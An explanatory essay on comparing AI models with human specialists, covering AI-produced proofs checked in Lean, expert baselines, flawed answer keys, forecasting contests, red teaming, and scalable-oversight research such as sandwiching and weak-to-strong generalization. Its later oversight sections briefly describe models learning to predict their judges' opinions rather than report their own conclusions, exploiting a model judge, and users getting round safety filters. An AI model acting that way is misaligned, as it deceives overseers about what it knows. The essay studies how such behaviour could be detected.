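Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". A person can follow it and try the same count on other problems. That is about as close as mathematics comes to a causal account. Over six decades, specialists had proved many special cases but hadn't found the general argument, so Astra clears the fourth bar in this case. The benchmark doesn't test whether Astra itself could adapt the idea to a changed problem.

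The other solutions are harder to assess. Bloom found the disproof of problem 1 easier to understand after he recast it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. He considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and expects that working out how it relates to earlier research will take some time. Adamczewski and Bloom also caution that a small, overlooked change to a known method can be enough to solve a famous problem.

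### What a Lean proof guarantees

A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof and accepts it only if it follows from the axioms of logic and what the proof has already established. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asks about any proof that somebody claims to have checked in Lean: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a bug in Lean?

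Software can help with the last three, but the first needs a person. Problem 242 on Bloom's list asks whether, for every *n* above 2, the fraction 4/*n* is the sum of three different fractions of the form 1/*x*. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Suppose somebody wrote this in Lean using whole-number division, which drops the remainder. Then 4/5, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 would all equal 0, so 0 = 0 + 0 + 0 would count as a solution. Lean's kernel would accept a very short proof, but the real problem would still be open.

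Bugs are a smaller but real worry. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 could accept a bogus proof of that theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that two of them are unlikely to share a bug.

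A Lean check can't show whether a result is worth having, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes when discussing ten earlier OpenAI results. It also doesn't cover the plain-language explanation that comes with the code, and this became a problem with the most famous claim of the autumn.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity **u** of a fluid changes:

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + νΔ**u** + **f**, with ∇ · **u** = 0.

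Here *p* is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (a measure of the fluid's internal friction), and **f** is any external force. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point.

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can break down. The proof establishes two of the four official versions of the problem, labelled C and D, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Both versions allow an outside force, which OpenAI's proof needs because its fluid starts at rest.

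Mathematicians were already close. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using language models to help develop an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American reports that on 15 August they proved that the simpler equations for a fluid without friction can break down. OpenAI says, in an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it began after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. Its agents reached a proof in about 88 hours, generating about 130 billion tokens. The rumours, as OpenAI describes them, included no method, but even knowing that a problem can be solved is a hint, and earlier mathematicians didn't have it.

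The Lean code has held up better than the paper. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the code had passed checkers that community members built. But *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds that the code often puts stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the paper does, for example in Lemma 8.6. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led that study, thinks the code solves the problem but by a different argument from the published one. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Mathematicians therefore have good reason to believe the result, but the paper may not explain the proof that Lean checked.

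Few of them have learned much from it so far. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that it was very difficult to get any human understanding out of the 166-page paper.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted the stronger claim that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Five days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that they had not yet released a numerical certificate their proof depends on.

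### 722 manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each group answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, but the groups may not match the problems one to one.

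Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the mathematicians' group that advises OpenAI confirmed the results, but IBTimes Australia reports that the group has not endorsed them. OpenAI said that a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. It didn't publish the prompts, and the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat the claim as unverified until others can reproduce it.

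One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function is never zero at numbers whose real part is greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the much stronger claim that every zero except the negative even integers has a real part of exactly 1/2. Working with Claude, Alpöge found a proof of the full hypothesis, which he released on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The weaker claim therefore appears to be true, whether or not the manuscript's argument is sound.

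Alpöge's proof is the most thoroughly checked of these claims. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions. Specialists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves that statement. Several kernels then accepted the proof. Two of them have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false proof, provided the usual axioms of set theory are sound.

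The result is also very poorly understood. Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude then "far outpaced me", and he concedes that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. The result is therefore joint work and doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* adds that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI, and that mathematicians are still checking it. If that draft is correct, Claude did not go far beyond what people could do, although it helped to produce a finished proof sooner.

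Whether such a proof clears the fourth bar depends on what specialists count as an advance. Nearly all of them already believed the hypothesis and wanted to know why it is true. The reason is presumably somewhere in the 17 million lines, but until somebody extracts it, specialists know that the hypothesis is true without understanding much more about why.

In late October, OpenAI said that its model had solved part of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Outsiders cannot assess this claim because a committee of five physicists is keeping the 1,147-page proof private until it is convinced that the proof is correct.

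### Learning from attempts instead of examples

Unlike next-token prediction, reinforcement learning needs no text to copy. In a simple version, the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and a checker gives each one a score of 1 or 0. Training then adjusts the model based on each attempt's *advantage*, which is its score minus the average. If only one attempt succeeds, the average is 1/16, so the success has an advantage of about 0.94 and each failure about −0.06. Training makes the steps in the successful attempt more likely and those in the others slightly less likely. The successful attempt can be one that no person would have written. But if all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

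AI systems can learn to play Go without imitating people. AlphaGo learned from strong players' games before it played against itself, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) began with random moves and used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games, which predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but was worse at winning.

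In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that the best models have little left to learn from human data in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that a model which copies human reasoning also copies its errors. A model trained on the thinking of 300 years ago, for instance, would explain the world with Newton's mechanics. To find out where Newton was wrong, it would have to make predictions, act on them and observe the results. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

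The results of 2026 support adding experience to human data, but they are poor evidence that experience can replace human data. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, these models start from human text. Astra could also consult 476,000 mathematics papers while it worked on Bloom's problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas. Results in mathematics and Go can also be checked exactly and quickly, while a system that learned virology from its own experiments might wait weeks for each score.

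How much reinforcement learning contributed to these discoveries is uncertain too. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who attributed a model's gold-medal-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad to general-purpose reinforcement learning and longer computation on each problem. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a comparison that separates the effects of the two for its 2026 models.

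### Whether training adds ability or draws it out

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning adds less than it seems to. They compared models before and after this training, counting a problem as solved if at least one of several attempts was right, as in the test of talkie's programs. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them with many. Suppose an original model has a 2% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, while a trained one always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model leads by 60% to 2%. With 256 attempts, the original model solves about 99% of the problems and the trained one still solves 60%. On this view, reinforcement learning is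 a form of elicitation that makes good answers more frequent but may lose some rare ones.

Two replies appeared within months. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by bad reasoning. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained model kept its lead over the original. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, in *ProRL* (2025), trained a small model for much longer than usual and found tasks that it could solve but the original could not, even with many more attempts. Yue and colleagues' result therefore seems to depend on how long the training lasts and how researchers mark the answers.

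The distinction also matters less for long proofs. Suppose a proof needs 50 correct steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A trained model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete it about once in 13. Nobody could have obtained the proof from the original model, even if training only drew out what was already there. Once a computer can check proofs, the people using the model need only one success.

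### Discoveries without an automatic check

Outside mathematics, people can disagree about whether the model made the discovery at all. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen disputed this account, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude had access to unpublished human knowledge of the system. A laboratory can test whether the enzymes work, but to find out who worked out what, someone would have to compare the group's records with what Claude was given and what it wrote.

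Open-ended research is even harder to check, because the researcher also has to decide what counts as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results. Two cases are a very small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. Still, these agents failed at a stage that Bloom's problems leave out, since Erdős had already decided what to ask.

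Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge this limit. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. A kernel can score a proof of a lemma but not the choice of which lemma to prove, so reinforcement learning has no similarly easy way to teach a model to choose well.

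## Scoring models against human specialists

*TasteVal* (2026) compares a model's choices of experiments, which no proof checker can score, with those of professional researchers. Like most such tests, it relies on an *expert baseline*, the score that human specialists get on the same test under stated conditions.

### Building a baseline

TasteVal recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to its tasks, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short review of it, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. At least two people then attempted each task. They had the same time limit and computing budget as the models, and the same AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, to write their code. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results,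 because the baseline would then have measured a person and a model working together.

The baseline for each task is the best human attempt. If specialists' scores follow a bell curve, the better of two people picked at random will score about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of ten about 1.54. The baseline therefore rises when more people take part, even if they are no better at the task. A model that scores below it may still beat a typical specialist.

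*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to report at least the number and qualifications of the people who took part, and anything about the recruitment that might bias the sample. The number matters because small groups give unreliable averages. If specialists' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of ten specialists has a margin of error of about 10 points. Developers are asked for qualifications as well because "expert" can mean anyone from a doctoral student to the head of a laboratory.

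### How the choice of people changes the result

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of contests that show how much a human baseline depends on which people are in it. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. The score is the average shift in agreement, compared with people who had chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The test doesn't require an answer key because it measures what people say they believe afterwards.

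| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | Issues sent 7 days ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 | About 16 hours of paid research, 7 of practice | 9.7 |

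The AI models shifted agreement by about 13 points. They beat the random online workers by 8.2 points but the elite debaters, who included four world champions, by only 4.6. A study that recruited only online workers would have made the gap between AI and people look almost twice as large.

The groups differed in several ways, so the table can't show which difference mattered most. Pay alone doesn't seem to explain the results, since the canvassers earned more than four times the debaters' hourly rate and did no better. During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement afterwards was small enough to be due to chance.

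Much of the AI's lead came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. The AI did better at the task the researchers set, but its lead is poor evidence that it knows something about persuasion that champion debaters don't.

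Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the non-political chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. However, the canvassers had to persuade strangers by typing, and nobody tested how the two would compare face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues add that other groups, such as experienced salespeople or politicians, might do better.

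### Beating most specialists and beating the best one

A model that beats 90% of specialists is still worse than one in ten of them, or 500 people in a field of 5,000. OpenAI's o3 was in a similar position when it outscored 94% of the virologists who took the same test.

"The model beat every specialist" is a stronger claim, but its strength depends on how many specialists were tested. Suppose a model is better than exactly 90% of the people in a field, and each test measures skill perfectly. It would beat all of five randomly chosen specialists 59% of the time (0.9⁵), all of ten 35% of the time, and all of 50 only 0.5% of the time. A model that beats all five specialists it is tested against could therefore still be worse than hundreds of others in the field.

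Test scores also depend partly on luck, so the top human scorer usually looks better than they are. If 100 equally good specialists each answer 25 questions, with a 60% chance of getting each one right, at least one of them will very probably score 80% or more. A model with a 75% chance on each question would be better than all of them but could still score lower than the top specialist.

The persuasion contests had this problem, because each person held only about 8 to 25 conversations on average. Hackenburg and colleagues corrected for this by pulling each person's estimate towards their group's average. After this adjustment, the highest of the 318 individual estimates was four points below the AI's. Without it, three people appeared significantly better than the AI, but about 16 would appear so by chance if everyone were exactly as good as the AI.

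The adjustment is sensible, but it would hide much of the advantage of an exceptional person who had held only a few conversations. The evidence that AI beats elite debaters as a group is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats the best debater in the world.

### Specialists and outsiders with the web

How well people answer questions can depend more on whether the questions are in their specialty than on how able they are. David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") in 2023, and it measures the effect of specialty directly. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. Other people who had or were pursuing PhDs in the same field then answered them, as did highly skilled people from outside it. The outsiders could search the web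 freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

The specialists scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they identified in retrospect. The outsiders scored 34%, when guessing would get 25%. If people either know an answer or guess, the share they know, *k*, follows from

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

By this estimate, the specialists knew 53% of the answers, while the outsiders knew 12% even with access to the web. An engineer judging a model's answers about chemistry is in the outsiders' position, and would often be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one even with a search engine.

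GPT-4 scored 39%, so in 2023 the best models were only slightly ahead of the outsiders and far behind the specialists. Developers now usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both specialist checkers and at most one of three outsiders answered correctly. These questions are probably more reliable, but the checkers score 100% on them by design, so their score is not a fair baseline for comparing models with specialists.

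Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, updated on 1 September 2026, ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45% and lists ten more models above 93%. Fewer than five questions separate first place from eleventh. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the test can barely distinguish them any more. The questions have also been public for three years, so some models may have been trained on them. At scores this high, a few mistakes in the answer key could determine the ranking.

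### When the answer key is wrong

If 10% of an answer key is wrong, a model that is always right scores 90%. A score of 95% would then mean that the model had agreed with at least half of the mistakes. In general, if a share *e* of the key is wrong,

score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *ec*,

where *a* is the share of the correctly keyed questions that the model gets right, and *c* is the share of the key's mistakes that it reproduces. A model with *a* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.8 scores 93.5%, which puts it above the model that is always right.

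A model can reproduce a specialist's mistake in an answer key because its training text contained the misconception that misled the specialist, or contained the answer key itself. It can also match the mistake by luck, since a model that picks a wrong answer at random on a four-option question has a one-in-three chance of picking the one in the key.

The mathematicians who wrote and vetted FrontierMath made far more mistakes than in this example. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. A human review followed, and the update of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Among the 50 hardest, it corrected 12 and removed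 7.

If each of these errors had made the stored answer wrong, a perfect mathematician could not have scored more than 58% on the old version. The limit may have been higher, since some of the corrections may have changed only a problem's wording. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the update while the ranking of models stayed similar, so the old scores had understated every model's mathematical ability without much affecting the order.

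Models helped to find these errors, which is some evidence that they are close to the third bar. But relying on them can also introduce a new bias. If reviewers look only at the problems that a model flags, they will miss any error in the answer key that the model shares, and the model will keep getting credit for that wrong answer on the corrected test.

### Questions that events will settle

Forecasting contests ask about things that haven't happened yet, so there is no answer key that a model could have been trained on. The forecasting website Metaculus (2026) runs a project called FutureEval, which compares AI models with the site's users and with a selected group of professional forecasters.

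This advantage disappears when researchers test a model on past events. Many papers claim that models beat top forecasters on questions with known outcomes, but *AI forecasting in 2026* argues against trusting these claims because information about the outcome can leak into the test, for example through a web page updated after the event.

The usual measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score,

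(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance gets 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, so lower is better.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute cautioned that it last collected human forecasts in 2024 and that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation, which becomes less reliable over time.

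Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which consistently do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. People working alone are a fair baseline for one forecaster's skill, but they understate how well people can forecast.

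The market questions have a further problem, because the people and most of the AI systems could see a recent market price before answering. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, Dominus (2026) calculates that an entrant who copied this price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The benchmark's own test models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, while answering "50%" every time would score 50.

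Much of a good score can therefore come from the crowd whose forecasts set the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The human scores are also based on only 39 people, who forecast once, and on 57 market questions with known outcomes.

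Contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time are better evidence. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December, reports the latest head-to-head result. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that is far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

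As groups, the best AI systems and these professionals are now about level. But four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual AI system, so the contest doesn't show that AI has overtaken the best people. The individual ranking could be partly luck, because it's based on only one season's questions.

Even a clear win would show only that the models predict better. A causal account should also help answer questions such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the models of the time did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the blog thought models were still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. Such questions are also harder to score, because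 we can observe what happened after the winning party took office but not what would have happened if it had lost.

### Bringing in outside specialists

Whoever writes these tests has to know what to ask. In fields their own staff don't know, developers bring in outside experts to look for abilities that nobody has written a test for. This is called red teaming. For GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security.

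An example in GPT-4's system card, the safety document published with the model, shows what a specialist adds. A tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, finding similar molecules and checking whether suppliers sold them. By combining these tools, the model found alternatives to a given compound that were available to buy.

By 2026, outside organisations were also running standard tests on models before their release, as SecureBio did when it tested GPT-5.5 on its virology questions. These tests give scores that anyone can compare with those of earlier models and human specialists, but they cover only what their writers anticipated. A specialist who explores freely can follow up a surprising answer, though the result depends heavily on who the specialist is and how much time they have.

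Both can miss rare behaviour. Suppose 50 specialists each try 100 prompts, and a dangerous answer appears once in every 10,000 responses. The chance that at least one of them sees it is about 39%. If a million people then use the model once each in similar ways, it will appear about 100 times.

Safety filters can hide an ability too. When a model refuses a question, the tester learns that the filter works on that question but doesn't learn how the model would have answered, and a user may later find a way round the filter. The laboratory trial with novices used models without the usual filters, but an outside tester can do the same only if the developer agrees.

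Recruiting specialists by field also misses questions that span fields. The evidence for treating Raynaud's syndrome with fish oil was split between two groups of researchers who didn't read each other's work. A developer could have hired a specialist from each group and still had no one who would think to ask a model about the connection.

Finally, outside specialists may mark down an answer that is better than the accepted view, as can happen when grading against the virologists' answer key.

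## Measuring the gap when no judge can check the answers

As long as specialists know much more than a model, a low mark from them is good evidence that the model is wrong. Once the model knows more than the best available judge, a low mark may instead mean that the judge is wrong.

Suppose a judge and a model answer the same yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. If the judge is right 90% of the time and the model 95%, they agree on 86% of the questions (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). They would agree just as often if their accuracies were swapped, so the agreement rate can't show which of them is better. When the model is better, it is right in about two-thirds of their disagreements, but every disagreement lowers its score if it is scored by agreement with the judge.

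Some answers can be checked independently, as when a forecast is compared with what happened or a computer checks a formal proof. Most medical and legal advice cannot be checked as quickly or as clearly. Another model could judge the answers, but *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* warns that the judge may have hidden biases, or that a stronger model may learn to exploit it.

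### Putting the model between two groups of people

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, a way to practise on this problem before it arises. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than non-specialists but worse than specialists. The non-specialists then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from specialists or anything specialists have written. At the end, specialists mark the answers. The non-specialists are in the position everyone would be in with a model past the third bar, except that the specialists can check afterwards whether its answers misled them.

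Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first such experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They used two sets of four-option questions. One came mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other tested understanding of a 5,000-word story, and participants had only five minutes to read it and answer. Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic chat model and another 100 on their own. The experiment used existing answer keys in place of the specialists.

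| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Specialists, or readers without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. On the exam questions, the model's help closed a little over half the gap between unaided people and the estimate for specialists.

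The participants did this largely by cross-examining the model. Some turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. With the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked for it in the text.

The participants were worse at knowing when to trust the result. When their combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right on only 81% of the exam questions. Bowman and colleagues also saw participants accept false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

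The experiment was easier than the real problem because participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which of their strategies worked. Nobody could give them that feedback on a question that no specialist can answer. The researchers also left out one person from each group who had scored far above the others without help, because a model can't supply knowledge or skill that a person already has. Leaving those people out makes sense for a sandwiching experiment, but it also makes it harder to notice when the model's help is useless.

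These scores are from 2022 and come from a model much weaker than current ones. In the more recent biology studies, novices with a model did well on computer-based tasks but had no clear advantage in the laboratory, so a beginner with access to a model that outscores specialists cannot always supervise it.

Sandwiching also requires specialists who know more than the model, so it can test a supervision method only below the third bar. Anyone who used the method above that bar would have to assume it still worked there.

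### Small models as stand-ins for people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisors with a small model. Their experiments at OpenAI had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. Its score on new questions is the *weak score*.
2. Have the small model answer further questions, and train a large model on those answers, mistakes included. The large model's result is the *trained score*.
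3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its result is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

The *performance gap recovered* is then

(trained score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score).

If the small model scores 60, the large model trained on its answers scores 72, and the ceiling is 80, the result is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.6. A value of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the small model's mistakes.

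The large model can outdo its teacher because it already has much of the ability it needs. Someone fluent in French could tell from a beginner's exercises that the task was translation, and would then translate better than the beginner. In the same way, the small model's answers may only need to show the large model which task to do.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. Training the most powerful model took about ten million times as much computation as training the least powerful.

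The best results came from 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, where the largest models often recovered more than half the gap. The strongest student recovered only about 25% of the gap when trained by the weakest teacher, but nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed.

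On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers and sometimes more than 40% with teachers close to their own size. With the same teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share. Training in stages, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, helped.

The worst results came from reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to how developers use human judgement in reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that this usual method would probably work poorly on models that surpass people.

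*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found a similar limit in image recognition, where the share recovered fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student widened. A method that works when the teacher is only slightly behind the student may therefore fail when the teacher is far behind.

### Where the comparison with people fails

With unlimited training data, a student trained only to match its teacher would reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly and recover none of the gap. For the same reason, a chess model at temperature 1 can't beat its best source. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this copying even with limited data. In reward modelling, when the teacher was much weaker, students often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen every training example once.

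Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. This encouraging result may not carry over to human teachers. Language models get far more training in imitating people than in imitating small models, so human mistakes may be much easier for them to copy.

The comparison is also too favourable because GPT-4's training text probably contained people answering similar questions, so the knowledge that the small model drew out had already appeared in writing. Knowledge that no person has could be harder to draw out because it would not have appeared there. Burns and colleagues ran a small test of this with image models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. These students still did much better than AlexNet, the older program that taught them, but they learned categories that people already use.

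The formula for how much of the gap the student recovered would be most useful when nobody has the correct answers, but it can't be calculated then because the strong ceiling comes from training on those answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same three steps as the usual procedure in later work, so newer studies that follow this procedure have the same limit.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, on certain tasks with numerical outputs, a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. If that held generally, researchers could measure improvement without an answer key. But the proof depends on assumptions about the models, and in the example of the judge and the model, the amount of disagreement did not show which was better. For classification tasks, the paper finds that the main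 limit is still the teacher, which has to do well on new questions and have confidence that matches how often it is right.

### Knowledge that a model doesn't state

A model that copies its supervisor's mistakes may still contain the right answer. Christiano and colleagues named the problem of extracting that answer *eliciting latent knowledge*. This is hard because training can reward a model for predicting its judges' answers instead of giving its own.

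Suppose specialists mark a set of training questions and get 3% of them wrong. A model that always reports the truth agrees with 97% of the marks, but one that perfectly predicts the specialists' opinions agrees with all of them, so training favours the second model. Removing the errors wouldn't make training favour the truthful model, because both would then score 100%. The two would differ only on questions that the specialists can't answer, which have no marks.

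Researchers can try to avoid this by reading the model's internal calculations, as Gekhman and colleagues did with factual questions. Burns and colleagues used correct answers to train a simple classifier on such calculations, which averaged 72% accuracy. Retraining the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. When they trained the model on a weak teacher's faulty answers before fitting the classifier, its accuracy rose to 78%, because the faulty teaching had made the right answers easier to find inside the model.

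But this classifier, like Gekhman and colleagues', needed correct answers to learn from. A classifier trained on specialists' opinions instead might detect the model's prediction of those opinions rather than the model's own conclusion. And even if it read that conclusion perfectly, the conclusion could still be wrong, as a person's sincere belief can be.

### Catching contradictions

True answers can't contradict each other, so a model's contradictions reveal errors even when nobody knows the correct answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for related questions to which a model gives incompatible answers. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the model gives 40% instead, at least one of the two forecasts is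 wrong, though nobody can tell which.

In general, researchers need a relation *P* between questions that guarantees a relation *Q* between the true answers. A model *f* passes the check if

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …).

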